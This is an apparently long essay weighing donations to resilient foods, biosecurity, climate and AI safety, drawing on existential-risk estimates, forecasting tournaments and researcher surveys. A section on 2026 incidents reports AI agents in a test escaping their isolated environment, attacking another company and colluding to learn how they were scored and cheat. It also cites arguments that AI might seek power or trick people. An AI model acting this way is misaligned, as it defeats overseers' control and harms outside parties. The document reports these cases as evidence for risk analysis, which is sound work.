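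Denkenberger co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which researches resilient foods and could benefit from the conclusion. Three of the paper's four authors have ties to it. ALLFED sent the survey to 32 researchers and received eight replies, four from its affiliates and two from the paper's authors. The paper acknowledges these biases and warns that doubts about the model "significantly" reduce confidence in the results. The summary by Denkenberger and colleagues on ALLFED's website omits that warning and gives a confidence of "at least 84%".

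### The Unjournal's reviews

The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, asked three specialists to assess *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. They gave it overall scores of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100, and all three rated the subject highly for relevance (Taylor 2023, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*).

Anca Hanea, an expert on modelling uncertainty, gave the 80. She praised the discussion of uncertainty but wanted the inputs better documented. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist and former colleague of Sandberg, considered it normal for people to study the subject they work on. He felt unqualified to judge the modelling.

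Alex Bates, who specialises in cost-effectiveness analysis, gave the lowest score and raised the most serious objections:

- **The comparison:** The paper compares resilient foods with AI safety and not with doing nothing. A mediocre case for food could therefore look excellent beside a poor case for AI.
- **The inputs:** With eight replies and one co-author's judgement behind them, the two versions don't confirm each other.
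- **The reversal test:** It covers only the ranges that the authors chose, and the true value of an input may lie outside them.
- **The cost:** Bates found it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could avert some 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war, particularly since transport and supply chains would have to survive.
- **The first dollar:** If the money buys an invention, early spending may achieve nothing until the invention works.
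- **The market:** If these foods would sell at a profit in a crisis, companies have a reason to develop them without donors.

Bates concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods on the strength of this paper alone.

In their published response, Denkenberger and his co-authors agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. If the true cost were ten times as high, the average dollar for food in the survey version would do only twice as much good as a dollar for AI safety. On the first dollar, they answered that early research is cheap and improves the odds of later success. They added that Sandberg had not seen the survey version's inputs, and that they wanted more money for food without taking any from AI safety.

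To meet the first objection, they also estimated in absolute terms that spending $100 million on food would save about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of humanity's potential per dollar, or one basis point for every $500,000. (The response converts this to 500 basis points per billion dollars, but the correct number is 2,000.) That cost per basis point is roughly 1/900 of the median funding threshold of $460 million. The estimate answers the objection to the comparison, but it depends on the same disputed inputs.

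### Two outside estimates

In 2022, Marie Buhl spent 15 to 20 hours on an independent estimate for *Speedrun*, one of a series of quick investigations by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. She considered a programme of food trials costing $10–100 million and estimated $260 million per basis point, with a 70% interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion.

Buhl estimated the existential risk from nuclear war this century at 0.18%. She guessed that the trials had a 15–60% chance of giving governments or donors strong food plans, and that such plans would remove 5–30% of the risk. Multiplying the middle values gives a cost closer to $50 million per basis point. The higher figure is probably due to how her software averages costs, which gives a lot of weight to simulations where the trials achieve almost nothing.

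Buhl estimated that ALLFED was about 100 times more optimistic than she was. They differed most over what happens after a full-scale nuclear war. Buhl put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12–2%, compared with 1–90% in the survey version of the food model. This disagreement alone removes most of the advantage of resilient foods. The middle of the range for AI safety in the Denkenberger model is about $220 million per basis point, so with Buhl's figure for food the two causes are about equally cost-effective. She thought that somebody should probably run the trials, but doubted that they belonged among the ten best projects on her team's list. Better protective equipment against pandemics had come out about ten times more cost-effective in a similar estimate.

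The other estimate excludes the far future. *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter*, by the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), put the yearly chance of a catastrophe that cools the land by at least 1 °C at about 1 in 400, mostly from volcanoes. Much of the expected harm came from cooling of 1 to 4 °C, at which governments could prevent mass famine by keeping trade open, wasting less food and feeding people the grain that now goes to animals. CEARCH therefore recommended prioritizing policy advocacy over developing new foods. The experts it consulted estimated that two people working for five years would have a 25% chance of achieving a significant policy breakthrough in one country.

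CEARCH estimated that a campaign costing about $1 million would prevent 6,000 expected deaths, at $167 each, and would be around 30 times as cost-effective as a typical charity recommended by GiveWell. A $1 million AI safety grant would have to lower the chance that everyone dies by about 1 in 1.4 million to match it. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety is about one-seventieth of that reduction, and the middle of the food paper's AI range is a little over half of it.

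The calculation is more useful to most donors than one about the next billion years, since eruptions leave a historical and geological record. But nobody knows how much a policy breakthrough would change what governments did in a crisis. ALLFED objected that CEARCH had underestimated both the likelihood of nuclear war and the amount of smoke it would produce. In reply, CEARCH reran its model with much more soot, and the cooling in a bad case (the 75th percentile) rose from 0.66 °C to 3 °C. CEARCH also warned that other nuclear powers could misread preparation for nuclear winter as preparation for war. It thought a general food security programme would largely avoid this danger.

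CEARCH's earlier *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* estimated that developing one new food would cost about $23 million and prevent 0.66% of famine deaths, making it 14 times as cost-effective as a top GiveWell charity. At that rate, $80 million would prevent about 2.3% of the deaths. In the survey version of the food model, the same sum avoids 30% of the long-term loss from a nuclear war. Famine deaths and long-term loss are different quantities, but the gap suggests that Bates was right to question the cost.

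### Losing electricity and industry

In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues applied the same method to another neglected danger, the widespread loss of electricity and industry. A solar storm, a cyberattack or a nuclear weapon detonated high in the atmosphere could shut down power grids, and an extreme pandemic could keep too many people away from work to keep industry running. Without fertiliser and fuel, modern farming would fail. Protecting the world's grids would cost about $100 billion, so the researchers considered backup plans costing tens of millions, such as shortwave radio links and ways of farming without machines.

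One version used a poll at an effective altruism conference and the other used Sandberg's judgement. Both gave about 99% confidence that the next dollar would do more good than one given to AI safety. For the 30 millionth dollar, confidence was 88% in the poll version and about 50% in Sandberg's. Like the food result, this supports a small programme much more strongly than a large one.

### Pandemics

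Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range for biological weapons is much wider, from $0.125 to $1,600 per life-year. They estimated the chance of extinction in three ways.

At a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk, the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would end humanity by 2100 and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used these as the ends of their first range, although only the 2% is for engineered pandemics.

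The second estimate starts from the risk of laboratory accidents. A US risk assessment put the yearly chance that experiments with dangerous pathogens in American laboratories would start a global pandemic at 0.002–0.1%. The paper doubles this to account for deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to account for research elsewhere, which gives a yearly chance of 0.016–0.8% worldwide. It then assumes that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, a figure it calls somewhat arbitrary.

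For the third, they extrapolated from past attacks and wars using a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event less likely by the same factor. For chemical and biological terrorism, that factor is about 3, so attacks that kill more than 5 billion people would make up (5 × 10⁹)^−0.5 of all attacks, or 1 in 70,000. If there is one attack a year and a tenth of attacks that large lead to extinction, the yearly extinction risk is 1.4 in a million. The same method gives 0.5 in a million for biological warfare.

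| Basis of the estimate | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| Survey in 2008 | 0.05–2% | $0.125–$5 |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016–0.008% | $31–$1,600 |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.005–0.014% | $18–$50 |

Every row assumes that spending $250 billion removes 1% of the risk and that extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ life-years. The cost per life-year therefore varies only with the probability of extinction, and both span a factor of 12,500. The 1% is also a guess. The World Bank had estimated that bringing health systems up to basic international standards would prevent at least 20% of pandemics, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a much lower figure because an attacker would try to defeat medical defences.

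With future benefits discounted at 5% a year, the survey estimate still gave $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year, below the $100,000 that rich countries often accept for health care. The other two estimates gave at least $190,000. If we count only the 8.2 billion people alive now, the programme costs about $152,000 for each life saved from extinction, even at the 2% risk. Its effect on ordinary pandemics could be worth more. If a disease like the 1918 flu, which killed over 50 million people, struck once during the century, a 20% reduction would save 10 million lives at $25,000 each.

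That is still much more expensive than bednets, but $250 billion for the world's health systems is far from a donor's best option. Cheaper projects include contingency plans for the worst outbreaks, tests that can detect an unknown pathogen, and more staff for the bioweapons treaty. In an invented example, $10 million for the treaty removes a thousandth of the risk of extinction from bioweapons. That works out to $500,000 per microprobability if the risk is 2%, or $100 million if it is 0.01%. Donors who rank biosecurity above AI safety therefore rely mainly on a higher estimate of the danger, whereas the case for resilient foods depends more on how little anyone has spent on them.

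### What has changed since 2022

The strongest result for resilient foods was for the value of the next dollar in 2022, and it no longer applies. Open Philanthropy gave a team at Penn State University about $3 million for research on emergency food, and ALLFED has also spent more. If returns are logarithmic, raising total funding from $1 million to $4 million cuts the value of the next dollar by three quarters.

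Denkenberger argued in 2026 that the case for spending hundreds of millions of dollars has changed little overall. Advanced AI may arrive sooner, which would leave fewer years for the preparation to help. But he thinks the war in Ukraine and advances in AI have raised the yearly risk of nuclear war, and that AI safety will receive far more than the $3 billion in the model. He notes that the paper's median cost for AI safety, $2.5 million per microprobability, is close to the 2026 figure of $1.2 million from the Impact List, which ranks donors by lives saved.

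The extra money for AI safety could plausibly offset the shorter useful life of food research. If AI safety eventually receives $12 billion, its next dollar does a quarter as much good as the model assumed. That would balance a fall in that useful life from 20 years to 5, but not a fall to 5 from the 75 years in the expert version. Denkenberger's argument also leaves AI's share of the expected loss at about 5%, and a donor who thinks AI risk has grown should raise that figure.

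He believes that AI has also made an engineered pandemic more likely. The two lower estimates by Millett and Snyder-Beattie leave out any technology that would make biological weapons much easier to build, and AI could be one. Biosecurity would reduce part of the risk from AI, because a good mask works equally well whether or not AI helped design the pathogen. Suppose a donor puts the risk from AI at 10% and the risk from other pandemics at 1%, and a fifth of the AI risk comes from people using AI to make pathogens. Biosecurity then addresses a 3% risk instead of 1%, so the risk that AI safety addresses is about three times as large instead of ten times.

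## How probable each catastrophe is

Toby Ord puts the existential risk from AI over a century at 10%, while Greaves and MacAskill use 0.1%. If every other input is the same, a dollar donated to AI safety has a hundred times the expected value under Ord's figure as under theirs.

Different definitions explain part of the gap between published estimates. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) estimates existential risk, which includes outcomes that people survive. The Forecasting Research Institute used narrower definitions in a 2022 forecasting tournament, where a catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Rose Hadshar reported the tournament's medians for AI, the Forecasting Research Institute for nuclear war, and Bridget Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, for pandemics. A dash in the table means the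 group gave no estimate.

| Who estimated what | Horizon | AI | Engineered pandemic | Natural pandemic | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters (2022) | 2100 | 2.13% | 0.8% | 1% | 4% | – |
| Catastrophe, domain experts (2022) | 2100 | 12% | 3% | 0.85% | 8% | – |
| Extinction, superforecasters (2022) | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.074% | – |
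| Extinction, domain experts (2022) | 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.55% | – |
| Existential catastrophe, Ord (2020) | 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment, AI researchers (2024) | None given | 10% | – | – | – | – |

How the risks rank depends on which loss a donor cares about. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

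Climate change fits the tournament's definition of catastrophe poorly because its harm is slow. Bressler's estimate of 4 million deaths a year at 4 °C of warming would come to about 20 million over five years, or 0.25% of humanity.

Ord warned readers not to treat his numbers as precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying that they are meant to show the right order of magnitude. His 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, describes how the risks have changed but gives no new numbers. He thought that the climate risk had fallen and the nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to lapse, and the foundation that supplied about 45% of the money for nuclear peace work had pulled out. His accounts of pandemics and AI were mixed. Vaccines had become faster, but AI tools could help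 an attacker. Language models had absorbed a great deal about human values, but the largest companies in the world were now racing each other to build them.

### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 80 experts on one of the risks or on existential risk in general. They made individual forecasts, then joined teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to change each other's minds.

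Because forecasters can't be rewarded after an extinction, the institute used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. This method rewards participants for predicting what the others will say. The institute also paid for persuasive arguments.

The median expert gave a 20% chance of some catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He wrote that many of his colleagues saw recent AI progress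 as another round of hype, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

Some of the expert medians come from very few people. Thirty experts gave forecasts for an AI catastrophe and 13 for a nuclear one. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, so the hundredfold gap over extinction from an engineered pandemic depends on their answers. The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and half of the experts dropped out.

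Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088%. But superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting each other's forecasts, and they may have done so just because they know each other.

Their record so far doesn't settle who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI did reach that level. Both groups overestimated climate technology, expecting machines to be capturing at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, when the true figure was 0.01 million.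 Across all 38 questions the groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no clear relation to a person's view of the long-run risks.

It would be reasonable to raise the superforecasters' AI figure somewhat, since they underestimated AI progress and finished forecasting before ChatGPT came out, but it is less clear by how much. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters who had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% raised this to 1% when told to assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, by 2070. Experts went from 2% to 6%. So even when both groups assume that AGI arrives, their estimates of how likely it is to cause extinction differ sixfold.

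### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question was about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

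AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, with a quarter of respondents giving at least 25%. Only 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

Survey estimates of these risks depend a good deal on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes when asked how good or bad advanced AI would be for people. When asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, between 41% and 51% gave more than 10%, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. The answer format had a much larger effect when the Forecasting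 Research Institute asked the public about extinction. People who answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, gave risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A staff member expected a smaller effect among the tournament's forecasters, but the institute hadn't tested that.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered nearly the same question as the researchers, and their mean was 50.5%. Some people who publish on AI may not have thought about extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety.

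In a newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts questioned in late 2025 judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed a million people or cost $100 billion. A bad enough series of cyberattacks could cost that much without killing anyone, so the result provides almost no evidence about the risk of extinction.

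### What the estimates rest on

Climate forecasts have the firmest basis. Ord divides the question into how much carbon people will emit, how much warming it will cause, and how much damage the warming will do. Emissions are now well below the worst of the standard pathways. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C. Scientists can check emissions and warming estimates against measurements. Nobody has a comparable model of how warming would end humanity, so the published figures for that are guesses, much like the figures for AI.

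The historical record sets only a loose upper limit on the probability of a nuclear catastrophe. Most forecasters counted no such catastrophes in 77 years, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Some used the rule of three, under which an event that has not happened in n years probably has a yearly chance below 3/n. That gives an upper limit of about 4% a year, and a chance that high would make a catastrophe almost certain by 2100. Forecasters therefore also looked at near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, and had to judge how close each one came. The resilient foods model relies on similar judgements. To estimate the chance of extinction, forecasters also had to decide whether to believe models of nuclear winter, which nobody has observed. This may be why experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of two on nuclear catastrophe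 and by a factor of seven on extinction.

Natural pandemics have centuries of data. Forecasters commonly estimated that diseases killing more than 1% of humanity within five years have occurred at a rate of about 0.3% a year, which implies a 20–24% chance by 2100. They lowered this to 4–8%, mostly because of modern medicine. Engineered pandemics have no such record. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the two groups of forecasters mostly agreed where there was clear past data and disagreed about things that had never happened.

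Estimates for AI rest on chains of argument. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave these probabilities for events by 2070, each assuming the ones before it:

1. People can build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform humans at important tasks: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but look useful anyway: 40%.
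4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage: 65%.

Multiplying these four probabilities gives about 14%. After adding further steps for the loss of human control, Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe, which he later raised to over 10%. Lowering each of the four probabilities by 20 percentage points cuts the 14% to 2.4%, and no data could show whether the lower probabilities are more accurate.

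### Discounting weak evidence

One way to discount a weak estimate is to give it only partial weight. Suppose a donor is 90% confident that the sceptics are right and the AI risk is 0.01%, but leaves a 10% chance that the researchers' median of 10% is right. The expected risk is then

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.009%

A donor who is 90% sure that the higher figure is wrong would still arrive at an estimate only ten times lower. To reach 0.1%, the donor would have to be about 99% sure that the researchers are wrong. Weak evidence is a reason to be unsure of the probability, which is different from thinking it is small.

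A weighted geometric mean gives 0.02% instead, and makes sense if the two numbers are noisy estimates of the same quantity. If one of two incompatible accounts of AI is true and the donor doesn't know which, an expected-value calculation needs the ordinary average. The donor should use the same rule for the other risks. For climate, the ordinary average of the three guesses behind the one-basis-point estimate is nearly four times that estimate.

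Still, this reasoning has limits, because it gives a sizeable probability to almost any disaster that respectable people fear. Donors also tend to notice a cause because someone has given it a high probability, and the highest of several rough estimates is more likely than the rest to be too high. That is a good reason to lower the AI estimate, though probably not by a factor of a thousand.

### Sceptics of AI extinction

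In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the idea that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they far surpass people. He argues that this would require rapid growth to continue for a long time, but that research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips, for example, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. One slow stage, such as building hardware, can also limit the overall rate of improvement. He thinks such a strong claim needs much better evidence than its supporters have given.

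If Thorstad is right, one system is much less likely to suddenly overpower everyone. His argument applies less to slower dangers, such as a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll in which 26% of 103 AI researchers said that AI can already speed up its own development. This is compatible with Thorstad's view, since faster research for a few years need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

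In a 2024 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. A forecaster can get a probability from past cases, a well-tested theory or personal judgement, they write. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no such theory, so the estimates rest on judgement, and nobody has shown that forecasters can judge such rare and distant events well. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, which would give people time to keep control through audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access.

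Their objection to the numbers applies to the superforecasters' 0.38% as much as to the researchers' 10%. It is also harder for a donor to act on than for a government, because anyone who chooses between AI safety and bednets on expected value assumes the AI risk is above or below some level, even if they never write it down.

Others doubt the account of how AI would physically kill people. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, says that assembling a virus depends on sequence, temperature and order, and that one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a clever enough system could trick people into doing the laboratory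 work. This might get around the system's lack of a body, but the virus would still have to work. To cause extinction, it would also have to reach people on remote islands, so Xing's point counts more against extinction than against a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

### The 2026 incidents and the warnings from developers

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, two research organisations that investigated at OpenAI's invitation, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to cheat on it.

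This is evidence for Carlsmith's third step, because the agents tried to do better at a task by taking access that nobody had given them. It also weakens the reassurance in Ord's 2024 talk that language models are not inherently agents. A donor who raises the probability of the third step from 40% to 60% in response would raise Carlsmith's original overall estimate from 5% to 7.5%.

The incident is much weaker evidence about the later steps. The agents broke into computers while trying to beat a test. To kill most of humanity, agents would have to get the physical means to do it and keep going while people tried to stop them. The investigators' findings do not show that any current system could do either. Someone who already expected AI agents to break rules but thought extinction unlikely has little reason to change their mind.

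AI developers' own risk assessments typically compare a model with a threshold for some dangerous ability and do not estimate the chance of extinction. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. That judgment is a reason to raise the estimate for AI-assisted pandemics, but it is not itself a probability estimate.

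The much-quoted numbers come from individual employees. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that his colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another prominent researcher, gave no number but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in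 the very near term".

AI researchers know the systems better than most outsiders do, but the worried ones are more likely to speak up. Palisade Research, which published interviews with 12 current and former employees, acknowledges that its sample is not representative. Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe also requires understanding governments, laboratories and armies, not just how models behave, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of those institutions.

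### Short timelines and the other risks

How much a donor should discount dangers that would come after advanced AI depends on when that AI arrives. In the 2024 survey by AI Impacts, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, compared with 2059 in the 2022 survey. But the date in the 2024 survey for automating every occupation was 2098.

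Suppose AI has a constant yearly chance of arriving, with a 50% chance that it arrives by 2042, and that its arrival always removes the other risks. On average, about 23 of the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 would then pass before it arrives. A danger with a constant yearly probability, such as nuclear war, would therefore count for about 31% of its usual weight. If AI instead had a 50% chance of arriving by 2098, the danger would count for 72%.

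Climate change loses more weight, because with the 2042 date a death from heat in the late 2090s would count for about 5% as much as usual.

The discount alone can change the order of the risks. Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and AI about 2%. Counting only 31% of the nuclear risk, as the discount does, lowers it to about 1.2%, below the figure for AI. Shorter timelines probably also raise the AI figure, since they leave less time for safety research.

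The discount rests on a strong assumption, that AI always removes the other risks. If AI removes them only half the time, nuclear war keeps about 65% of its weight and the late heat deaths keep about 52%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, the discount nearly disappears.

### How low the AI risk would have to be

A donor can see when the ranking changes by lowering the AI probability and holding everything else fixed. The table keeps Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion removes 1% of the AI risk, however large that risk is, and takes the costs of the alternatives from the earlier estimates. It leaves out the discount for short timelines.

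| AI safety compared with | What the donor counts | AI safety wins if the AI risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| CEARCH's food policy campaign, $167 a life | Near-term deaths | 7.3% |
| Bednets, $4,000 a life | People alive now | 0.3% |
| Climate gifts at $1 a tonne, 2.4 °C path | Deaths this century | 0.13% |
| Food trials at $260 million per basis point | Permanent losses | 3.8% |
| Biosecurity that removes 1% of a 1% risk for $1 billion | Permanent losses | 1% |
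| Climate gifts at $1 a tonne, 0.01% existential risk | Permanent losses | 0.0003% |
| Bednets | 10¹⁴ future lives | 0.00003% |

For donors who count only people alive now, ordinary disagreement among forecasters can change the ranking. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, donating to AI safety has slightly more expected value than donating to bednets. It has much less at the 0.088% estimated by the best reciprocal scorers among them, and ten times the expected value of bednets at the experts' 3%.

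For longtermists, the exact probability of an AI catastrophe matters a lot when comparing AI safety with food or biosecurity, but less when comparing it with climate or bednets. At 0.1%, AI safety has a lower expected value than both the food trials and the biosecurity programme. Doubts about AI risk should therefore move a longtermist's money towards those causes long before they move it towards climate. Climate is the better donation only if AI risk is below a threshold, and using Ord's 0.1% for the existential risk from climate raises that threshold only to 0.003%. Of the century-long AI estimates that Hadshar lists, only Fodor's 0.0005% is lower.

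## How much would be lost

For a donor who counts 10¹⁴ future lives, AI safety starts to have a higher expected value than bednets at an AI risk about 10,000 times lower than for a donor who counts only people alive now. This is entirely because the first donor counts more lives as lost.

### Parfit's two wars

Bostrom's case for preventing extinction starts from Parfit's judgment that a war that kills everyone would be far worse than one that kills 99% of people. With today's population, a war that killed 99% would leave 82 million survivors. If their numbers then grew by 1% a year, the population would return to 8.2 billion in about 460 years. A war that killed everyone would kill only another 82 million people, but nobody would be born afterwards.

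The further ahead a donor looks, the worse the second war is compared with the first. If the donor counts only people already alive, it is 1% worse. Over the next three centuries it is only about 7% worse, because the population after the first war would by then have recovered to only a fifth of today's. If humanity would otherwise have 10¹⁴ descendants, it is roughly 2,000 times worse.

Parfit's judgement therefore depends on the survivors of the first war recovering, and on humanity lasting a very long time if it avoids the second. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, a blog post about his paper of the same name, Thorstad says he thinks survivors could rebuild civilisation and probably would, but he objects to the assumption that humanity would last a very long time.

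### The same risk in every century

The paper, *High risk, low reward* (2023), starts from a simple model by Toby Ord. Every century of human life is worth the same amount, v. Every century also carries the same chance of extinction, r, and nothing has any value after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

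Suppose donors cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later centuries as they were.

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
2. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r) ÷ r for what follows, which adds up to v ÷ r.
3. Multiplying the two gives f × r × v ÷ r, or f × v.

Cutting a risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century. Cutting a 2% risk by a tenth raises the chance by only 0.2 points, but survival is then worth 50 centuries, so the gain is the same. When the risk is high, donors have more to prevent, but whatever they save will probably not last.

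If donors know the absolute reduction in risk, the value is instead f × v ÷ r, where f is the change in probability. Reducing the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) is then worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% a century as when it is 20%. Prevention is therefore worth less if later centuries are expected to be riskier.

Thorstad tried several ways to restore the large numbers. If each century is better than the last by a fixed amount, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. With no growth, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century at once is worth only five-ninths of a century.

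Greaves and MacAskill's lowest figure for future lives, 10¹⁴, equals 10,000 centuries with 10 billion people in each. Humanity would last that long on average only if existential risk were about 1 in 10,000 a century. Ord puts the total risk over the next century at 1 in 6. If it stayed at that level forever, surviving this century would add six centuries on average, or 60 billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety would then fall from 100 lives per $100 to 0.06, a little over twice what bednets achieve.

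Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that, once common errors in the calculations are corrected, the value of reducing existential risk is well below the leading estimates, possibly low enough to threaten the case for prevention.

### The time of perils

Many people who think the risk is high, including Ord, believe that humanity is passing through a time of perils, and that the risk will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through it. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations acquire the power to destroy themselves before they learn to limit its use.

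If the high risk r lasts for N centuries, nearly all the value of a cut made now comes from the chance that it carries humanity through to safety:

r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × f × value of a safe future

The table shows what Thorstad found for a one-tenth cut in a 20% risk, measured in centuries of today's value.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
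|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Protection against a danger is worth a lot only if the danger is short and the safety afterwards is almost complete. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend would pay a lot for protection on Saturday, because they would then probably live a long life. If they faced the same risk every day for a year, one day's protection would be worth very little.

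Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. If it is high today because people have invented dangerous technology, more powerful technology should raise it further. Defenders of the hypothesis need a reason to expect the risk to fall instead.

One proposed reason the risk would fall is that humanity will become wiser. Ord hopes it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, as a person does while growing up. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail. A united world would take extinction more seriously than separate nations do, but India and China each contain over 15% of humanity, so unity would multiply the number of people at stake for them by less than seven. For the United States, with about 4% of humanity, the factor is roughly 25. Both are far smaller than the 2,000-fold reduction from a 20% risk to 0.01%.

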